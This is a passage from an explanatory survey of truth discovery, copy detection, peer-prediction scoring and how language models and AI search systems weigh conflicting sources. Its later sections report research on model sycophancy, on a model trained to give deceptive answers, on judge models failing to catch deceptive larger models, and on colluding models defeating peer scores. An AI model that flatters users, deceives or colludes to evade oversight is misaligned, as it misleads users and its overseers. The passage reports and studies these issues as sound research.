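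The sources must also answer enough of the same questions. With 20 shared questions, the standard error of each 2*r* − 1 is about 0.2, nearly as large as the 0.24 in the denominator above, so the result is almost meaningless. With 2,000, the standard error is about 0.02. At least three of the sources must also have some skill, because a guesser's agreement with others carries no information.

The last condition is that the sources' errors are independent. Sources that copy each other can easily all give the same wrong answer, and when the truth is unknown, this can't be distinguished from agreement on the right one.

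### Copying

False stories that have spread from source to source include a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy of United Airlines (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*).

Truth discovery can fail when sources copy each other. If D and E in the example copy all of C's answers, all three are wrong on questions 1, 2 and 7, and they win each of those votes by three to two. C, D and E then match all seven accepted answers, so the method rates them as perfect. A and B, who are always right, match only four and get a reliability of 4/7. Further rounds strengthen the mistake. If the reader knew to drop D and E, A and B would outvote C on all three questions.

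The best evidence of copying is a shared error. Two good sources often agree because both are right, but they rarely make the same mistake independently when many wrong answers are possible. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) brought source dependence into truth discovery. For two sources that are each right 80% of the time, the table shows how many times more likely each result is if one copies 80% of its answers from the other than if they are independent.

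| The two sources give | 100 possible wrong answers | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 400 | 4.2 |
| Different answers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One shared wrong birthplace is therefore strong evidence of copying, unlike a shared wrong "yes". When the 2009 method finds probable copying, it reduces the weight of the copiers' votes. With these numbers and near-certain copying, C would count for 1 vote, D for 0.2 and E for 0.04, so their combined 1.24 votes would lose to the two from A and B.

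But the program has to identify which answers are wrong, and in the example it can't. It starts by accepting the copiers' answers to questions 1, 2 and 7, so A and B appear to share three errors while the copiers appear to share none. Using the figures in the table, the evidence for copying is about 154 to 1 for A and B and less than 4 to 1 for any two of the copiers, so the program would flag the wrong pair. Detection only works if other sources outvote the copiers often enough to expose some of their errors. It is also slow, because it compares every pair of sources. In Waguih and Berti-Équille's tests with 10,000 sources, algorithms with copy detection took over ninety minutes, while most of the others that could handle that many sources took under 16 seconds.

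Comparing the sources' wording avoids the first problem, because it doesn't require knowing which claims are true. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The real share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, so it lacked many of the matching articles. Most of the matches examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication.

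Their program found 92% of reprints that had been shortened and stripped of the agency's name, but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second test checked for names, numbers and dates absent from the earlier article. It caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written separate articles from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

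Missing even one copy can mislead a reader who simply counts independent sources. In the researchers' simulation, a liar published a false claim and ten copies, and the learner accepted any claim with two apparently separate origins. With a 92% chance of catching each copy, at least one goes undetected 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and the learner then believes the lie. Neither test helps if two outlets agree on a lie without copying each other.

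Reports can also be partly dependent, as when three reporters hear the same official but take separate notes. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to when each is right 65% of the time. The answer is 3 if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are exact copies. The common advice to count each source once is therefore right only for exact copies. Two strong language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, followed that advice almost perfectly when the errors were unrelated, which moved their answers further from the correct probability.

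### Starting from known answers

A few known answers can correct the errors that copying causes. Suppose the reader in the copying example learns only the answer to question 1. With the earlier prior for comparable outlets, worth 12 hits and 8 misses, A and B now have 13 hits each and the copiers have 9 misses each. The log-odds weight is then 0.49 for each of A and B and 0.29 for each copier, so A and B's answers to questions 2 and 7 win by 0.97 to 0.86. In the next round, the lead widens to 1.73 against 1.12.

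The program has to set the starting weights from the known answer. If it first took a majority vote on the other six questions, the copiers would still match six of the seven accepted answers while A and B matched five, and the errors on questions 2 and 7 would remain.

Google's Knowledge-Based Trust, which Section 1 compared with PageRank, used known answers like this on a huge scale. It also had to separate errors on web pages from errors made by the sixteen programs, called extractors, that read the pages and turned them into facts such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The extractors made far more mistakes than the pages contained, so a simple method would have counted the extractors' errors against accurate pages.

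Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two say Kenyan, and two don't mention it. But the extractors report each nationality twelve times, so counting each combination of page and extractor as a source produces a tie. Their model instead works in two layers:

1. It estimates what each page really states. An extractor that finds 99% of the statements on a page and invents 1% adds 4.6 to the log-odds when it reports a fact and subtracts 4.6 when it doesn't. A poor extractor, with rates of 33% and 22%, adds 0.4 or subtracts 0.15.
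2. It estimates which statements are true. If a page has accuracy *A* and there are *n* possible wrong answers, its vote is ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)). With an accuracy of 0.6 and ten wrong answers, each page's vote is 2.7, so four pages against two give "USA" a probability of 99.5%.

The model then updates its estimates of how accurate the pages and extractors are, and repeats the process. The researchers ran it on 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages. They scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites that had at least five facts which, by the model's estimate, the extractors had read correctly. Most pages had too few facts to be judged on their own, so one version of the model merged pages from the same site.

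They checked the results against Freebase, a public database. They counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase gave only other values for the same item. They also counted impossible facts as false, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds. This gave 1.3 billion labelled facts, of which 11.5% were true. The table gives the resulting Brier scores.

| Model | Default starting values | Starting values from known answers |
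|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Two layers | 0.105 | 0.054 |

Separating the two kinds of error helped, but using known answers helped much more. With default starting values, both models were much better than chance at ranking true facts above false ones, but neither clearly beat a trivial forecast that gave every labelled fact an 11.5% chance of being true. That forecast would have scored about 0.10. The improvement from known answers may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same labels were used to set the starting values and score the results.

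The researchers checked high-scoring websites by hand and rejected fifteen, none for inaccuracy. Twelve offered mostly trivial facts, such as the statement on a Hindi film site that its films were in Hindi. The others were off topic or had extraction errors. The researchers assumed in their model that sites were independent, because nobody could yet run copy detection on billions of pages.

### Twelve algorithms compared

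Waguih and Berti-Équille implemented twelve truth discovery algorithms and tested them on five real collections of conflicting claims. A different algorithm had the highest precision on each collection, where precision is the share of the claims an algorithm accepted that were true.

| Claims about | Best algorithm | Its precision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | MLE | 1.000 | 0.980 |
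| Flight times and gates | Accu | 0.911 | 0.821 |
| Weather | TruthFinder | 0.644 | 0.631 |
| City populations | AccuNoDep | 0.854 | 0.821 |
| Biographies | 2-Estimates | 0.709 | 0.707 |

The winning algorithms beat majority vote by 0.03 on average, but a reader wouldn't have known in advance which one to choose. The algorithms' average precision was slightly below that of majority vote on all five collections. The perfect score for books is also misleading, because MLE, a close relative of Dawid and Skene's model, needed the data in a different format, and the reported figures are only possible if that version contained no false claims.

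Copy detection improved the results on flights but worsened them on weather. Accu, which adjusts for both accuracy and copying, scored 0.911 on flights, compared with 0.792 for AccuNoDep, the version without copy detection. On weather, Accu scored 0.523 and AccuNoDep scored 0.644. The researchers attribute Accu's low weather score to the natural similarity of weather data, which makes agreement a poor sign of copying. The weather results are also doubtful because the "right" answers came from another forecasting website, AccuWeather.

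The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings on the books, but those settings weren't the best ones for the other collections. Two algorithms gave different results from one run to the next.

Source quality had a clearer effect in simulations with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. Nearly every algorithm scored close to 1 when 80% of the sources were always right, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4, worse than guessing, when 80% were always wrong and each question had only a few competing answers. Scores improved with more competing answers, probably because the bad sources then contradicted one another. No algorithm did well when the sources ranged from always wrong to always right. The researchers expect that real websites may vary as widely.

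### Language models for truth discovery

A language model can reconcile conflicting claims without any of these formulas. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the conflicting values for a book, film or flight and asked it for the correct ones. They compared it with majority vote and three other truth discovery methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of true values found with the share of returned values that are true. With the best prompt for each collection, the model outscored the best older method by 0.78 to 0.70 on books, 0.82 to 0.80 on films, and 0.91 to 0.82 on flights.

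The model might have memorized the flight timetables during training, so the researchers replaced the flight numbers with meaningless codes. Its best score fell only slightly, to 0.90. But the websites' names were still visible, so the model could have used prior knowledge of their reputations.

The language model probably gained part of its advantage from handling differences in format better. The older methods treat "8:00 AM" and "08:00AM EST" as different answers, while a language model can recognize that they match. The prompts also showed one item at a time, so the model couldn't learn from one flight which website to trust about the next. It resolved individual conflicts well but, unlike truth discovery, didn't estimate a source's reliability from its wider record. The comparison also omitted Accu, the 2014 winner on flights.

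The results also depended on the prompt wording and the model. When the prompts for books used general words such as "entity" and "source" instead of "book" and "seller", the scores fell to between 0.38 and 0.53, below the best older method's score. Claude Sonnet did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on books but scored only 0.34 on flights, where it found about a fifth of the true values.

Language models may also be more practical than truth discovery when decisions must be made immediately. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery and copy correction process a whole collection at once, while AI agents that share a memory have to decide on each new entry as it arrives.

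But a language model can treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. One model, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from the same wire story made no significant difference. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting the three reports as one.

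Removing the copies from the model's input worked better. In a simulated news stream, giving each model only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most about 4 points.

Asking several language models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents built on the same family of models, or searching the same documents, may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. Dawid and Skene's model would treat the agents' shared errors as agreement between good sources, as it would with C, D and E.

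## Scoring people by one another's answers

Truth discovery works with claims that people have already made. Someone who can question the sources directly can ask how they expect others to answer, and can pay them in a way that encourages honesty. Peer prediction sets these payments by comparing people's reports with one another.

The simplest version, known as output agreement, rewards two people when their answers match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture. Output agreement discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

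### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a score that can reward an answer even when most people disagree with it. It asks each person two questions:

1. What is your answer?
2. What percentage of people do you think will give each answer?

The score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" and 60% of people say yes, but people predict that 75% will. "No" gets 40% of the answers but was predicted to get 25%, so it scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. "Yes" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The capital is Harrisburg, so the correct answer scores higher than the majority's, and calculating the scores doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

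Predictions earn a score too. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the full formula for a person who chooses answer *k* and predicts a share *y*ⱼ for each answer *j*:

score = ln(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* Σ *x̄*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ)

Here *x̄*ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, and *ȳ*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is the information score. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If everyone in the survey predicted exactly 75%, each would get a prediction score of −0.05. With *α* set to 1, people who answered "no" would score 0.42 in total, and people who answered "yes" would score −0.28. Since 40 people in every 100 gain 0.42 and 60 lose 0.28, the scores add up to zero, as they always do when *α* is 1.

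People can expect to score better by answering honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence of what others think. People who believe "no" should expect more "no" answers than people who believe "yes" would, so each side expects the crowd to underestimate how common its own answer is.

Suppose everyone starts out giving Philadelphia a 50% chance of being the capital. They also agree that 90% of people would lean towards "yes" if it were the capital, and 60% if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a person who leans towards "yes" should be 60% sure that it is the capital and predict that 78% of people will say yes. A person who leans towards "no" should be 80% sure that it isn't and predict that 66% will say yes. The table gives the information score that each should expect if everyone else is honest.

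| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| Leans towards "no" | −0.12 | +0.17 |

Both do best by telling the truth. Output agreement would have rewarded the person who leans towards "no" for lying, because that person expects to be outvoted by about two to one. Here, truth-telling is an equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The prediction score works like the logarithmic score from the first section, so an honest prediction is also the best one.

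### Honest answers and right answers

A method that gets honest answers may still fail to pick the right answer or identify the experts. Prelec designed the truth serum to encourage honest answers, which can still be wrong. Someone who scores 0.47 on the Philadelphia question might have guessed.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017 to choose whichever answer is "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than people predicted. This always picks the right answer in the example, because everyone's prediction is a weighted average of 90% and 60%, so the average prediction lies between the two. The real share of "yes" is 60% if Philadelphia isn't the capital, which is lower than predicted, and 90% if it is, which is higher.

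In their own tests on 490 questions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, reused the seven datasets from those tests to test a successor that produces a probability. The new rule doubles the crowd's average forecast and subtracts what people expected that average to be. If the average forecast is 60% but people expected it to be 70%, the result is 50%.

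This successor scored better than a plain average of the forecasts on four of the seven sets, though only barely on one of them, and worse on the other three. Its average Brier score was 0.211, worse than the plain average's 0.205. (Wang and colleagues used Brier's doubled scale, so their scores are halved here and below.) The original rule never scored better than its successor, partly because it gives yes-or-no verdicts, which the Brier score treats as complete certainty.

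The rule fails when people misjudge how common a false belief is. Suppose 10% of people think the moon landings were staged, but people predict on average that only 5% do. "Staged" then scores ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69, and the rule selects it. The argument for the rule assumes a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is to be true and how many people would give each answer, depending on which one is true. It also assumes that a minority know the truth and realize that most people don't.

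### Forecasts that have no outcome yet

Other peer scores apply to probabilities, including forecasts about distant events. *Proxy scoring* replaces the missing outcome with the crowd's average forecast, adjusted because averages tend to be too close to 50%. A common method averages the forecasts' log-odds and doubles the result, which turns 70% into 84%. A forecaster who said 80% would then score 0.002, and one who said 60% would score 0.060.

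If the proxy is right on average, it ranks forecasters correctly. Let *q* be the true probability of the event, *p* a person's forecast and *v* the variance of the proxy. The expected score against the proxy is

(*p* − *q*)² + *v*

The expected Brier score in the first section has the same squared term, and in both cases only that term depends on the forecast. But if the crowd is biased, proxy scoring penalizes anyone who sees the mistake. Lehmann notes that its inventors admit the method doesn't fully guarantee honesty. He also cites an experiment on unlikely events in which proxy scoring and the Brier score improved accuracy by about the same amount over asking people without any incentive.

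*Surrogate scoring* corrects for the proxy's errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start with a stand-in for the outcome, *z*, such as another person's yes-or-no answer. Let *e*₁ be the probability that *z* says "no" when the truth is yes, and *e*₀ the probability that it says "yes" when the truth is no. If *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) are the ordinary scores for the two outcomes, the surrogate score is

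if *z* says "yes": [(1 − *e*₀)*S*(*p*, 1) − *e*₁*S*(*p*, 0)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

if *z* says "no": [(1 − *e*₁)*S*(*p*, 0) − *e*₀*S*(*p*, 1)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the event happens, and someone forecasts an 80% chance of the event. The Brier score would be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The surrogate score is −0.16 when the stand-in is "yes" and 0.84 when it is "no". If the event happens, the stand-in is "yes" 80% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, the same as the Brier score.

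The errors cancel out on average, but the correction adds noise. Over 100 questions, chance would typically move this forecaster's average score by 0.04. If the stand-in were wrong 40% of the time, it would typically move the score by 0.15, which is larger than most differences between forecasters.

Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so Liu and Chen estimate them from how often people agree across many questions. Their method resembles the algebra used in the previous section to recover three sources' reliabilities, and it also requires independent errors. In addition, the questions must be similar, and we must know from outside the data whether "yes" or "no" is more often the right answer.

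*Reciprocal scoring* randomly divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's median. Lehmann describes a test by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online each did ten forecasting tasks. Those with reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. But the researchers used a separate team of superforecasters as the other group, and told participants that they would earn the most by predicting that team's forecasts. The result shows that people forecast better when they try to match a respected panel, but it is weaker evidence that two ordinary groups would make each other more accurate.

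A *self-resolving prediction market* applies a similar idea to trading. The market can close at random after any trade, and it pays earlier traders according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. The last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts, so the final forecast should contain the most information. But if all the traders make the same mistake, the market will still pay them.

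### Choosing forecasters by their peer scores

Peer scores can also help a reader decide whom to listen to before any question resolves, which contribution weighting cannot do. Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of yes-or-no questions: four from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, both year-long forecasting contests, and the seven from the 2017 study. They calculated five peer scores for each person. For each question, they averaged only the forecasts of the people ranked highest by one of the scores, using the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was more.

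Equal weights gave an average Brier score of 0.145 across the 14 sets. Selecting people by peer scores improved it to between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on which score the researchers used. Each version was significantly better than equal weights on at least eight sets and significantly worse on one.

The table shows average results for the best of the five scores, which rewards people whose answers correlate with those of a randomly chosen peer over many questions. It also includes a simpler method that keeps everyone and doubles the crowd's average log-odds.

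| Source of the questions | Equal weights | Everyone, with doubled log-odds | Best peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 sets) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.088 |
| 2017 study (7 sets) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160 |

On the tournament questions, simply making the crowd's forecast more extreme did at least as well as peer selection, so finding the good forecasters wasn't necessary. Peer selection did better on the 2017 questions, where the majority was wrong much more often and making its forecast more extreme made the mistakes worse. Even then, on one set, the selected people scored 0.268, worse than equal weights (0.237) or saying 50% every time.

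The scores identified many of the better forecasters. When Wang and colleagues listed the top 30% of people by each of the five scores, about half of the people on each list were on all five. About 60% of those were among the most accurate 30%, twice the share expected by chance.

Scoring people by one another's answers can be accurate enough to improve a group average, but it may be too inaccurate for judging one person. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) examined students who grade one another's work and receive a mark for how well they grade. A typical student grades only three to six submissions per assignment. In simulations and on real grading data, most peer prediction methods measured the quality of a student's grading worse than simple baselines did. The methods that measured it best were also easy to manipulate. Adding a statistical model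 of how graders make mistakes made some methods both more accurate and harder to manipulate.

Burrell and Schoenebeck also point out that a score can be right on average and still be unfair. A student who deserves a B would not accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F.

### Replication Markets

Replication Markets used surrogate scores in a large project where most questions would never be answered. It was part of a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, to estimate how likely thousands of social science findings were to hold up if someone repeated the study. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, expected only about 100 repeat studies with new data and 150 with other existing data, with results taking about a year.

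The project combined surveys with betting markets. Similar markets had correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 104 earlier studies, but each of those studies had a result to settle the bets. To keep people interested in questions that might never have a result, Liu and colleagues calculated surrogate scores for the survey answers each month and gave prizes to the top scorers.

Liu and colleagues report that participation increased after the prizes began, although they had no comparison group. Forecasts weighted by surrogate scores correlated strongly with the market prices. This correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who share a mistaken view of a study could make both the survey and the market wrong. Liu and colleagues say they cannot claim to have identified the real experts.

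They also describe a way to pay for forecasts without peer scores, by checking a few claims at random. If each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, the market multiplies payoffs by 20 for the studies that are repeated and pays nothing for the rest. The expected payment is the same as if every claim were checked, so people have a reason to forecast all of them honestly, although most good forecasts earn nothing.

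### Small groups, collusion and confusion

The truth serum's guarantee applies to very large groups. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, call this its biggest limitation, because Prelec's proof assumes infinitely many people. A finite group also works if it is large enough, but the size needed depends on the common prior, which the organizer doesn't know. In a group of five, each person's answer adds 20 percentage points to that answer's share, so people can noticeably affect how common their own answer looks. A later variant, the robust Bayesian truth serum, works for yes-or-no questions with as few as three people.

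Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone in the Philadelphia survey swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, all the scores would stay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no method of this kind can score honesty higher than such a swap unless it uses some information about the prior. Real groups may find other ways to cheat. Liu and Chen cite a peer prediction experiment in which people settled into dishonest patterns more often than honest ones.

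A few people who don't care about their own scores can also change everyone else's. In the Philadelphia survey, suppose that 5% of people predict that only 0.1% will say yes, while the rest still predict 75%. The geometric mean of the predictions falls to 54%, and the score for "yes" rises from −0.22 to +0.11. Each person in the 5% loses about 3.5 points for the bad prediction, but that won't stop someone who only wants to influence the result.

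Incentives also can't work if people don't understand them. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and found the evidence that they make people more truthful "sparse and weak", mainly because most are too complicated to explain. He advises against using them in science, policy or business yet, and suggests testing simpler ones. An instruction to predict what superforecasters will say is much easier to follow than a formula with a ratio of logarithms.

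### Getting honest answers from AI models

AI models can follow complicated rules, and many answers from one model come closer to having a common prior than answers from a group of people do. Mytsyk and colleagues used these properties to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They gave a small model, SmolLM3-3B, true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question, they collected 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction. They scored the responses with the truth serum and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones.

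On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when a user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers. Accuracy without the user's opinion fell by two points, which could easily be chance, so the model probably didn't learn new facts. It became more likely to report its existing beliefs, which is the purpose of the truth serum. Mytsyk and colleagues warn that the same training would preserve errors if a model's beliefs were wrong.

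The method didn't work reliably on other models. Of four more small models, only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and the researchers had used correct answers to choose which version of Phi-3 to test. They trained each model only once.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the truth serum's incentives. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well, although that reward doesn't depend on the model's answer. Rewarding only the answers made the model give the same answer to everything. The robust truth serum has a stronger guarantee of honesty but didn't reduce sycophancy, while another method with a weaker guarantee did. The training took about 80 times as much computation as two methods that learn from correct answers and worked about as well, so it makes sense only where correct answers are scarce.

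Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model predict what another model will say:

score = ln P(other model's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other model's answer)

If reading one model's answer raises the predicted probability of the other model's answer from 10% to 40%, the score is ln 4 = 1.39. An informative answer should help predict the other model's answer because a model that solves a tricky problem can often also show where others will go wrong.

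Researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the scores was about sixty times smaller. In a separate test, judge models that graded answers directly did worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

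This could help check models that are too capable for their overseers to grade. But only one of the four models that supplied the answers for retraining was told to deceive, so an answer that predicted the others well was usually honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that it approximately remains one when models start with different beliefs, if the pool of models is large and diverse enough. They leave collusion an open problem. If most of the models told the same lie, that lie would predict the others' answers very well.

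### Shared errors in AI models

Models can give the same wrong answer without colluding. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open models from three families, collecting 25 answers from each model to every question. Neither this rule nor majority voting nor weighting by confidence consistently improved on a single answer. No method did better than chance on questions about events after the models' training.

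On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the surprisingly popular answer was usually wrong, and choosing the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. The models averaged only 5.7% on these questions, where guessing would get 50%. The exam's creators had rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so the remaining ones were likely to mislead models. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions, but it shows that the rule can favor the wrong answer when hardly any respondent knows the truth.

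The models' similarities go beyond shared facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still made choices with a correlation of up to 0.35.

Asking one model repeatedly doesn't reliably expose its mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model repeated its error in all three further responses for four of nine wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet did so for two of eight. Using different companies' models may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that when AI models judge other models' answers, the errors of judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

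Agreement between models can still be useful when their wrong answers vary. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement is a good way to select answers to reasoning problems, where correct solutions coincide but mistakes can differ widely. It also finds that this method is limited by how often all the models agree on the same wrong answer.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on Colombian law, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model got 90.5%, but the researchers needed the correct answers to identify it.

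## How AI search systems judge the sources they retrieve

A language model can look up a fact instead of relying on memory, but its answer then depends on the sources it finds. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, means having a language model answer from documents fetched for the question. Suppose someone asks an AI search system whether drinking water with a meal weakens digestion. A hospital's website says that it doesn't, and several lifestyle blogs say that it does. The system reaches an answer in four steps:

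1. *Search.* It fetches the documents whose text best matches the question.
2. *Filtering.* It drops some of them or changes their order.
3. *Reading.* It gives the remaining documents to the language model.
4. *Combining.* Where the documents disagree, the model settles on an answer.

A system could use a source's reliability at any of these steps. The search could skip sites with poor track records, the filter could remove their pages, the model could be given each site's record along with its pages, or the system could take a weighted vote among the sites. Ordinary RAG instead ranks documents by relevance alone, as Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, so a blog post about water and digestion can outrank a hospital's general page on the stomach. More relevant evidence may not be more useful, either. In *ForecastGym*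 (2026), a test of AI forecasters, the number of items retrieved and how closely their wording matched the question had almost no relation to the Brier score.

### Restricting what the model reads

Searching only good sources is the simplest way to keep out bad ones, but it leaves many questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. One version searched about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and the other searched the open web. Both received the same 287 questions.

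Experts objected to at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 answers they reviewed from the version that searched the web (35%), nearly always because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected much less often to sources in the version that used curated articles, and only because they were out of date, but that version often found nothing on the subject and declined to answer. Listing trusted sites in the web version's instructions raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Fluent and relevant answers were no more likely to have sound sources, so readers couldn't have used those qualities to spot the bad ones.

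A search system can instead search widely and then discard the weaker sites. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models to rate websites and compared the ratings with each site's PageRank. The best model's ratings correlated with PageRank at about 0.75 when it was given only the site's address. Adding text from the site usually made the ratings worse. On 120 yes-or-no questions with ten documents each, keeping the documents from the highest-rated sites produced more correct answers than keeping the most relevant ones.

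That is encouraging, but PageRank measures popularity, and the gossip sites in Section 1 had high PageRanks and poor accuracy. The researchers also chose subjects, such as medicine, in which obscure sites were likely to be wrong. The same filter could do harm on a subject where a small specialist site is more accurate than a famous one.

### Learn2Discern

If the search and the filter let a bad source through, the model has to discount it while reading. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this. Their test, Learn2Discern, came out in July 2026 and works as follows:

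1. Ask the model a question with a numerical answer and record its reply.
2. Multiply the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim.
3. Tell the model that a named news site gave this answer, and ask what it thinks now.
4. Measure how far the model's answer moved.

For example, one question was what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. If a model first answered 30%, was given a newspaper's answer of 80%, and then answered 50%, its answer would have moved by 20 points.

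The researchers drew 4,248 questions from trivia collections, real search queries, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. They chose 132 news sites, with equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at each of three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combined several existing ratings of news sites, so they reflected other people's assessments of each site, not a count of how many of its claims had proved true.

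*Source discernment* is how much more a model's answer changes in response to reliable sources than to unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured it as the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change. Over about 670,000 trials with 13 models, the correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relation. The size of the change correlated slightly more with the site's popularity, at 0.07, but both correlations were weak.

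The method of calculation might have lowered the correlation, because an answer in millions can move much further than a percentage. A second measure avoids this by comparing only trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The models' answers moved further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. This is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the conclusion stands.

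The table gives each model's results. *Truth discernment* is the correlation between how far a model moved its answer and how much closer the claim was to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column shows how often a model kept a correct answer when given a wrong one.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
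| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.036 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | −0.01 | 54% |
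| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |

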